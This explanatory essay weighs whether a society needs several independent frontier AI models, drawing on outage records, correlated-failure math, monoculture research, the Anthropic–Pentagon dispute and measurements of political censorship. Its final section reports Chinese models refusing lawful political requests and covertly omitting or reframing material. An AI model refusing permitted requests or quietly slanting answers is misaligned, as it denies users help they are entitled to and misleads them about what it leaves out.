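# Why a society might want several independent frontier AI models, and why a few are likely to exist

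## What is a frontier model, and what makes two of them independent?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others adapt to many uses. Most chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service software run on such models. The most capable foundation models are called frontier models. They cost so much to build that only a few organisations can build them, and many people and firms depend on them. Much of the debate over AI policy therefore concerns how many such organisations there should be and how many there will be.

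### How one model comes to sit beneath thousands of products

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a kind of model that had begun to replace the purpose-built systems of earlier years. More than a hundred people at Stanford University wrote the paper.

Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out random. The training program hides a word in a passage of text and has the model assign a probability to every word that might fill the gap. In an example from the Stanford group, a sentence about liking some kind of sprouts leaves the kind blank, and a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "Brussels". The program then computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability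 the model gave to the hidden word. A p of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with other passages, through trillions of words. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the hidden word is the right answer. This phase is called pretraining. The computing power used to train and run a model is called its compute.

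Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but does little else reliably, so companies adapt it to make a product. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the intended task. They can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and write instructions into the prompt. They can then add filters, databases and other ordinary software. All of this costs most buyers far less than training a model from scratch, so thousands of firms adapt models and very few pretrain them.

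By 2021 almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a handful of models, such as BERT and T5. Bommasani and colleagues called this homogenization. They saw a benefit, since an improvement to the base model can reach every system built on it, but they warned that defects can spread the same way, creating "single points of failure". The word "foundation" conveyed both that such a model is incomplete until someone builds on it and that a bad one endangers every system that depends on it.

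Their warning rested more on the structure of the field than on measured failures, although they could cite several studies of bias in particular models. They also thought that defects would not always reach the user. They wrote that a model that sometimes produces toxic text might be tolerable if whoever deploys it takes precautions. But they admitted that nobody understood well when these models fail, and precautions work only for defects somebody has found.

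### Frontier models and the organisations that train them

A frontier model is a foundation model at or close to the best capability available at a given date. A model can therefore drop out of the class when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and *California SB 53* (2025) set one at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training. Ten thousand chips running continuously, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in about 116 days.

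A fixed compute threshold soon stops singling out the most advanced models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, says the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was probably Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025. It projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The Californian legislators anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, from 2027, whether to update the definition.

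The relative definition has its own weakness, because "close" is vague. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so that others can run and modify it. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. A four-month cutoff would count Kimi as a frontier model but not Ergo, and a two-month cutoff would exclude both. The lag also varies by skill. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (November 2026) cited an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview,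 an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own frontier models rather than adapting or reselling someone else's. As of December 2026, the three leading companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Chinese developers of open-weight models include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) lists the first four.

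The numbers of developers, models and products differ widely, so current and expected frontier developers have to be counted separately. Apple alone lists five models in its latest family, from one small enough for a phone to one that needs a data centre, and uses them in Siri, its photo editor and many other features. The number of models also depends on what counts as one. Epoch AI counts training runs, and treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch projected 200 models for 2030 in its median scenario, but only about 11 models that year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. In its conservative scenario, just one or two developers keep up the spending.

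### Five layers of independence

Two models are fully independent if they share no owner, weights, main training sources, essential suppliers or controlling government. Few pairs meet all of these conditions, so independence is a matter of degree, and it helps to specify which of these things two models share.

A model's owner sets its price, decides what it will refuse to do, and can withdraw it. If a company keeps several models on its own machines, they are all exposed to the same management, lawsuits and risk of bankruptcy. Publishing a model's weights reduces users' dependence on the developer, because it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. It also frees users from the developer's own limits, such as its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity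 within three days of the model's unveiling in July 2026, and that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers. Once the weights were published, other organisations could host the model themselves.

Products that run on the same weights share whatever the model learned in training, except where later training has changed it. With open-weight models, outsiders may not be able to see the connection. The two House committees point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in another product without disclosing its origin. The committees' chairmen want American replacements for Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but they are right that this is technically possible.

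Training data links models more subtly. Most developers draw on the public web, so some overlap is normal. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a much tighter link. The developer sends the stronger model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them, all without access to the stronger model's weights. The new model may pick up habits and errors along with skills. Researchers can measure how often that happens by comparing the mistakes of different models.

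Distillation can happen with or without permission. The House committees accuse major Chinese developers of using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Apple, by contrast, has a license from Google. In January 2026, Google and Apple (2026) announced that Apple's next models would be "based on" Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, as saying in June that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. Apple's head of AI said that four of the five models were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", which MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) interpreted as distillation rather than wholesale adoption of Gemini. That is the natural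 reading, but Federighi's statement would also be true if Apple had started from Gemini weights that Google never released. The public statements therefore establish that Apple used Gemini's outputs as training data, but it remains a little uncertain whether Apple also used Gemini's weights.

Customers rarely see the chips and cloud services that models run on. Apple pretrained its five models on Google-designed chips called TPUs, and it runs the largest on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. A user who keeps both Siri and Gemini in case one fails therefore depends on Google's cloud for both, at least for the hardest requests.

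Finally, governments can shape a model through the laws that bind its developer. In the clearest allegation of this, the House Select Committee on China found in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek covertly manipulates results to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee is not a neutral observer of China. Governments elsewhere also shape models through law, but more mildly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, and all three must follow the state's 2025 requirements to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Although they compete commercially, they are also subject to the same federal government.

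### An example: Composer 2 and Kimi

Anysphere, an American company, makes Cursor, a program in which software engineers write code with the help of AI. In March 2026 it had a coding model under its own brand, Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the team made it. The team compared several existing base models, partly by how well each predicted Cursor's own code, and picked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at any one time. They continued its pretraining on a large body of data, most of it code. They then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions, rewarding correct and concise code.

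Composer 2 and Kimi have separate owners. Moonshot has no stake in the Cursor product, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. But Composer 2's weights derive from Kimi's. Reinforcement learning updated all the parameters, so the two sets of weights no longer match, but Composer 2 still carries whatever Moonshot's training data left in Kimi, and published weights do not reveal what that data was. As for suppliers, the Cursor team trained on Nvidia chips, and Anysphere holds its own copy of the weights, so Composer 2 would keep running if Moonshot closed.

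Independence is hardest to judge at the layer of government. Beijing cannot switch off a copy that an American company holds, though anything that Chinese rules put into the base model might survive later training. Pressure has come from Washington instead, and Anysphere told the House committees that it may drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Cursor and SpaceX have also been working together on the Grok models, so a single coding tool now has ties to both Moonshot, through its weights, and the makers of Grok, through its owner.

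Other American companies have done the same. Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to lawyers, built its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, on Kimi K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. A business that bought its coding tool from one of these American firms and its legal tool from another would have two products built on Moonshot's models, though on different generations of them. Its risk would be less spread out than it might believe.

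Anysphere, which makes Cursor, calls Composer 2 a frontier-level coding model. But Moonshot did the original pretraining, so Anysphere is an adapter in this case, and a count of frontier developers should leave it out. Under California law, however, a firm that modifies a large enough base model might count as a frontier developer, because the state adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning.

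### Whether several are desirable, and whether several will exist

People who argue about the number of frontier developers often mix up two questions. The first is whether a society is better off with several independent models than with one. The answer depends on what goes wrong when everybody relies on the same model, how much the society values a choice between models that behave differently, and whether a single careful developer would be safer than several in a race. The second question is whether several will exist, which depends on the cost of entry, what customers will pay, and what governments do to help their own developers or hinder foreign ones.

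Whether several frontier models are desirable and whether several are likely to exist are separate questions, and an argument that settles one does not settle the other. Several models might be desirable in a market that tends towards one, in which case a government that wanted several would have to pay for them or restrain the leader. Or a single project might be safer while rivalry between states keeps producing more, in which case reaching one would take a merger by law or by treaty.

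Forecasts about whether several frontier models will exist have a mixed record. Bommasani and colleagues expected the cost of building foundation models to keep rising until even start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to compete with the big technology companies.

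## What goes wrong when everyone relies on one model?

Reliance on a single model can do harm in three ways. The service can stop, a defect in the model can affect every user at once, or decisions across a whole market can get worse even though the model works as intended. Outages are frequent and well documented. The evidence on shared defects is thinner, and the argument that collective decisions can get worse is mostly mathematical.

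### Outages

Late on 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update restarted the network software on many of OpenAI's servers. The restart clashed with another program and wiped the servers' network routes, so the machines could no longer communicate. According to OpenAI, error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and about 25% for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Engineers received alerts immediately, but they had no emergency tool to restore the connections and had to reinstall the affected machines. Full recovery took more than 15 hours.

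The model itself caused neither that failure nor the one a year later. OpenAI (2026) traced the outage of 2 June 2026 to a configuration change that made one internal service connect repeatedly to a system shared by several products. For a little over two hours, the overload slowed the API, blocked some ChatGPT logins, and made Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, reject customers as if they had exceeded their usage limits. A company that gave ChatGPT to its office staff and Codex to its programmers could not have used either as a backup for the other that night.

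Separate companies can also share a point of failure. Cloudflare, a company that stores copies of websites in data centres close to their visitors, handles about 20% of the world's sites. On 18 November 2025 it had an outage that lasted about five and a half hours. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) says that the outage disrupted ChatGPT and that Claude, Anthropic's model, reportedly had problems too.

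The cause of a joint failure is not always clear. Schoon's *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* (2026) reported simultaneous outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 3 September 2026, shortly after 8 a.m. Pacific time. All three companies acknowledged problems that day, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down* (2026). But they identified no common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that outsiders couldn't see. Customers who leave a broken service can also overload another, so even providers with no technical connection might fail together.

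These outages are a reason to have more than one supplier, but not necessarily more than one frontier developer. If two companies host the same open-weight model on separate machines, one can keep serving users when the other's network fails. A second developer matters more when the problem is with the model itself or its owner's terms.

### When a supplier and a customer fall out

In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, ended their partnership while the technology was working normally. In late 2024 Anthropic had become the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Until early 2026 its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Military staff used it mainly to summarize large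 amounts of intelligence, and it was not connected to weapons.

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026).

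The military could not stop using Claude immediately. Days after the order, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a CBS News report that American forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran. On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC story, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, a little over seven months after the order. The Pentagon missed its target of the end of August because too many of its systems contained Claude.

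The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the designation. She observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse authorised tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

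Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind its rivals even if the two sides had never quarrelled. He led the Pentagon's side of the negotiations and is hardly neutral about Anthropic, but his point holds whoever was right about the contract.

Having several developers helped the Pentagon and weakened Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the blacklisting. It accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility at first, and added limits on surveillance only after a backlash from its staff and the public. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, compel it to change them or do without. When there are several, a developer that insists on a safeguard can lose the contract to one that does not, which is a disadvantage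 of competition for anyone who favours such safeguards.

### The chance that two suppliers fail together

Suppose that each of two suppliers is down for a fraction p of the time. Let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the suppliers always fail together. The chance that both are down at a given moment is

p² + ρp(1−p).

The first term, p², is the chance that both fail by coincidence, and the second, ρp(1−p), is the extra risk from common causes. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, where ρ is the amount by which the chance of joint failure exceeds p², divided by p(1−p). That divisor is what the excess would be if the two always failed together.

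If each supplier is down 1% of the time (p = 1%), a customer with one supplier loses about 88 hours of service a year. With two suppliers whose failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If the correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0.3, both are down about 0.31% of the time, or 27 hours a year. That is about thirty times longer than with independent failures, but still less than a third of the 88 hours lost with one supplier.

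The value 0.3 is only an illustration, but a realistic one. If both suppliers depend on one component, such as Cloudflare, and it causes about 30% of each supplier's downtime, ρ is about 0.3. Adding a third supplier that uses the same component would hardly help, because all three would still go down when it fails. The buyer would do better to replace one of the first two with a supplier that doesn't depend on that component.

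### A defect that every user shares

Customers notice an outage at once, but a flaw in what a model has learned can go undetected for a long time, because a wrong answer about a drug dose or a loan applicant may look just like a right one.

Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, written for a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers sell nearly identical technology with the same vulnerabilities and blind spots. Corrigan's precedent is the July 2024 outage in which an error by CrowdStrike, a computer-security company, disabled systems at airports, hospitals and government agencies. The outage illustrates how far one supplier's error can spread. But it did not involve an AI model and was obvious immediately, so it is weak evidence of how often a popular model contains a serious error that nobody has noticed.

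When everyone uses the same model, a fix reaches everyone as fast as a defect does. The most dangerous errors are therefore the ones no one has found, especially those that affect the same people each time.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies that last problem. It says a person suffers a systemic failure if every decision-maker they deal with misjudges their case or turns them down. When this happens to a social group, the paper calls it systemic exclusion. To measure the problem, the paper divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent.

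Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of qualified applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers all use the same model in the same way, 10% are rejected by all three, which is 100 times as many. Each employer still makes as many mistakes as before, so none of them can detect the change from its own records.

Human recruiters share prejudices too, but some firms are more biased than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview, so an applicant whom one firm treats unfairly may do better at the next. If firms use the same software, that variation can disappear. At the time of the paper, the hiring-tool vendor HireVue had 700 corporate customers, including more than 30% of America's hundred largest companies. Rejection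 by every firm is not always unjust, since a lawyer who has not passed the bar exam, for example, should be rejected everywhere.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes models fail the same people. On three datasets used to study fairness, sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. The team tried CLIP, which handles images, and RoBERTa, which handles text, and found that much depended on how they adapted the model. Outcomes were more alike when they trained only a simple classifier on top of the model than when they also adjusted the model's weights. Both models are tiny by today's standards, but the result suggests that companies that adapt a shared model only lightly, as many now do by writing instructions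 into the prompt, have more reason to worry than companies that retrain it.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why models trained on the same data can all fail the same people. If a small group of qualified people makes up a fraction p of the population, a random sample of n people will include none of them with probability (1−p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, that probability is about 37%. If the sample misses the group, every model trained on it may reject the whole group, because nothing in the data distinguishes its members from people who do not qualify. Training more models on the same sample won't help, but a larger sample will. With 5,000 people, the probability of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

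This argument gives only limited support to having several developers. Three developers with separate samples of 1,000 people would all miss the group about 5% of the time, the same as one developer with all 3,000. Additional independent data protects the group, and several developers supply it only if they look in different places. Cohen and colleagues find that extra models can help without new data when errors depend on random choices made during training, such as the starting weights. Repeating the training can then produce a model that is right about someone the first model got wrong. They prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of every model failing the same person shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

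### Worse decisions when nothing breaks

The third harm can occur without an outage or unusual defect. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can make worse decisions as a group when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any alternative they have.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's basic model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can observe. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human assessor or an algorithm available to both. The two assessors make mistakes independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate in its ranking, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate in its own. Social welfare is the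 total value of the people hired.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are worth 10, 8 and 0. The algorithm ranks them correctly, as ABC, with probability 0.8 and wrongly, as BCA, with probability 0.2. Each human assessor produces the same two rankings with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. A firm hiring alone would prefer the algorithm, because its first choice is worth 9.6 on average, compared with 9.5 for an assessor's.

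If both firms use the algorithm, they hire A and B whenever it is right, for a total of 18. When it is wrong, the first firm hires B and the second hires C, for a total of 8. The average is 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 8 = 16.

With two assessors, a single mistake doesn't lower the total. If the first firm wrongly takes B, the second still hires A as long as its own assessor is right. If the first firm takes A, the second hires B under either ranking. C gets a job only if both assessors are wrong, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The average total is 0.9375 × 18 + 0.0625 × 8 = 17.375.

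| Who ranks the candidates | Chance that C gets a job | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use the algorithm | 20% | 16 |
| Both firms use their own assessors | 6.25% | 17.375 |
| One firm uses each | 5% | 17.5 |

This example shows only the loss of welfare, not why both firms would choose the algorithm. With these numbers they wouldn't, because a firm whose rival uses the algorithm can expect a hire worth 8 if it does the same and 8.7 if it keeps its own assessor. The firms would settle on one using the algorithm and the other keeping its own assessor, which also gives the highest total.

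Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem is that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will want to use whatever its rival does, even though both firms would be better off if neither used it. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either is better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second then prefers a separate ranking to the remaining candidates on a shared one. The second condition is that a firm does worse when the rival hiring before it ranks more accurately, because that rival is more likely to take the best person.

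The proof begins with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human assessors. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers to use its own assessor. If the algorithm improves enough, the firm will switch, so at some level of accuracy in between it is indifferent. At that level, two firms that share the algorithm each do exactly as well as a firm that uses an assessor while its rival uses the algorithm. But by the second condition, the firm with the assessor would do better if its rival used an assessor too. So both firms do worse sharing the algorithm than they would if it did not exist. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but nearly all of the loss remains.

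A firm that adopts the algorithm takes better candidates away from its rival and has no reason to care about the rival's loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which each driver has a reason to take a new road, but everyone's journey gets longer when they all do. In the example with A, B and C, though, a more accurate rival does the second firm no harm, because that firm is certain to get B once the first has taken A.

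In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the loss from sharing the algorithm is about 4% of welfare. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases in which the algorithm turns a positive total into a negative one. But in one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and for some kinds of error with 15 candidates, sharing is better. The theorem therefore shows that the harm is possible, but not that it is typical. A loss of a few per cent would also be hard to notice, since no single decision looks wrong.

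Even an algorithm that everybody shares beats the human assessors if it is accurate enough, which in the example above means being right more than 93.75% of the time. AI models have improved a lot since 2021, so comparing one model with several may now matter more than comparing models with human assessors. Two independent models, each right 80% of the time, would give an average total of 17.6, against 16 for one shared model. At 99% accuracy, independence would still help, but much less, with totals of 17.999 and 17.9.

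Kleinberg and Raghavan count only the value that employers receive, and they assume that candidates accept whatever offer they get. Peng and Garg (2024), as summarised by Cohen and colleagues, found that monoculture can help applicants on average. Suppose two employers have one job each and applicants are evenly divided about which employer they prefer. If both employers use the same ranking, the top applicant gets both offers and chooses the better one, and the runner-up gets the remaining job, which is their first choice half the time. On average, 1.5 of the two people hired get their first choice. If the employers rank separately and make offers to different people, each person has only one offer, and on average one of the two gets their first choice.

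A shared ranking makes each applicant's prospects more all-or-nothing, but it does not increase the number of people who go without a job, because the number of jobs is the same either way. Peng and Garg found that the added risk falls disproportionately on people whose prospects were already uncertain. Applicants can therefore gain on average while some are systemically excluded, and a society that cares about the worst-off applicants could reasonably reject monoculture for that reason.

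### What a second supplier costs, and what switching takes

A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, told Scientific American that it is simple to take out one model and install another. The full transition takes months, because technicians have to disconnect each piece of software that calls the old model, and the new one must pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

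Staff also have to adjust when the model changes. People who have used a model for months know which requests it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new one's. The most skilled users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate routines around the old model.

A replacement that takes seven months to set up can't help during a two-hour outage. For a second supplier to be useful in an emergency, a buyer has to have its model approved, connected and tested in advance, and give staff enough practice with it. The buyer must also repeat the tests whenever either developer releases a new version. Where suppliers charge by use, the idle model may cost little, and most of the expense is probably in this preparation and testing.

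The formula for joint failure implies that, with p = 1% and ρ = 0.3, a second supplier that can take over instantly saves roughly 61 hours of downtime a year. Avoiding that downtime is worth about $61,000 a year to a firm that loses $1,000 for each hour without AI. A hospital or an army may value an hour far more, while a firm whose staff can wait a few hours may reasonably stay with one supplier.

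Alternatives may also suit users better. Michael said that soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, although he had an obvious interest in praising the replacements. A ready alternative also gives the buyer more leverage in negotiations. Corrigan notes that Pentagon leaders have complained for years that concentration among weapons makers makes it harder for the department to get good terms. But access to more models does not guarantee better tools. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed the military platform's lack of AI agents and API access.

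Protection against hidden defects costs more than protection against outages, because the second model has to run alongside the first. Suppose a buyer puts the same yes-or-no questions to two models, each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. By the same formula, both are wrong on about 1.7% of questions. They disagree on about 6.7%, which a person has to settle. If that person always decides correctly, the buyer pays for two models and some human labour to cut undetected errors from 5% to about 1.7%. The benefit depends heavily on the correlation, which researchers have to measure for actual models.

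Neither arrangement necessarily prevents the collective harm that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe. If every employer consults the same two models and combines their answers by the same rule, they all get the same ranking. That ranking may be better than either model's alone, but an applicant it places too low is still placed too low by every employer. Avoiding this requires different employers to rely on different models, which no single buyer can arrange by adding a second supplier.

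## Does a plural society need models with different values?

People disagree about immigration, gender and the proper powers of government, but an assistant that millions of them consult still has to answer questions on these subjects. The argument from pluralism is that no single assistant should do this for a whole society, however rarely it has outages or makes errors.

### The comparison with a diverse press

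The argument's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to be Meta's chief AI scientist. He observes that people increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of going to a library or an original source. Every assistant reflects choices about what to mention, what to treat as settled and what to refuse. None of these choices is neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality would look like. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a 2024 interview, he says that bias is "in the eye of the beholder". If one assistant answered most questions, those choices would narrow what the public hears and argues about.

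Democracies have never had an unbiased newspaper either. They have relied on many newspapers that are free to contradict each other, and LeCun wants many AI assistants for the same reason. He made the case again in a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He warned that culture, language and democracy would all suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled what everyone reads.

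The argument for variety applies only to an assistant's opinions and to how it selects and weighs facts. LeCun accepts that some facts are indisputable, and a society gains nothing from a model that gets them wrong. The argument also depends on how people use assistants. Someone who reads several newspapers and checks answers in a second model loses less from one slanted assistant than someone who relies on it alone.

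Slant is also harder to catch in an assistant than in a newspaper. Anyone can buy a newspaper and publish a rebuttal, but an assistant gives its answer to one person. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) points out that outsiders can find and count deleted social-media posts, whereas only the user who made a request sees the refusal. This strengthens the case for several models, because the simplest way to notice that one leaves something out is to ask another the same question.

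### Project Tapestry

LeCun thinks most countries can't afford to build their own frontier models. He wants them to share an open base model that any group can adapt. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched Project Tapestry for this purpose on 8 April, with LeCun as its chief science advisor.

Each partner in the project trains a copy of the shared model on data that stays on the partner's machines. The partner then sends its updated weights to a central hub, which merges them with the other partners' weights and returns an improved model for the next round. At the end, each partner can adapt the shared model and own the adapted version. A national library could thus use its archive to help train the model without handing the archive over.

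AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models in this way, and training continued locally when a site lost its connection. But halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had faster hardware than the Australian one, and had merged only a couple of Australian updates by the time it finished training on its own data. If that pattern persists, partners with little computing power may have little influence on the shared model, which would defeat part of the purpose.

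In another result, further pretraining on culturally grounded text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The project is for now an experiment in cooperation and has no frontier model to offer. It plans to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale one from summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the compute, data and money.

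### How much do today's models differ?

Models from different countries give surprisingly similar answers on ordinary domestic politics. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put a questionnaire from the 2023 Swiss election to 66 models from five countries and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models fell in a narrow band left of the parliament's centre, and their country of origin did not predict their position within it. On a scale from 0 for opposite answers to 100 for identical answers, leading models from different families averaged 92.3 with each other, while politicians of the same party averaged 88.6.

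The models diverged when Barmettler gave nine of them the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no on each. Google's model refused almost every time. Of the other eight, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote most often (97.9%) and xAI's Grok 4.20 least often (60.4%). GPT-5.4 may have memorized some of the results, since the votes went back to 2021. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums, and a model from the French company Mistral voted no on 40. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which Barmettler interprets as aversion to change. On these votes, most of the eight agreed more with the centrist parties than with the left. A voter could therefore get similar principles from every model but opposite advice on a particular ballot.

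Models differ much more on subjects that a government controls. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. The model with the 10% rate was the only Chinese one released before the rules took effect, which is consistent with the rules causing the refusals but does not prove it.

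Liu and colleagues isolated the effect more cleanly. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition, and changed only the names of cities and the word for the government. The table shows the share of these English-language requests that the models refused.

| Models | Activity in China | In a foreign democracy | In an invented place |
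|---|---|---|---|
| Four from China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, supplied a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When asked for the same petition in Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved collective action, even in support of a government. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of a government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support. American models were also more cautious about China than about other places, so the two groups differ in degree, though the difference is large.

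Counting refusals understates the problem. The models that Liu and colleagues tested deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright but often left out critical material or replaced it with an official framing. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models on political figures and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

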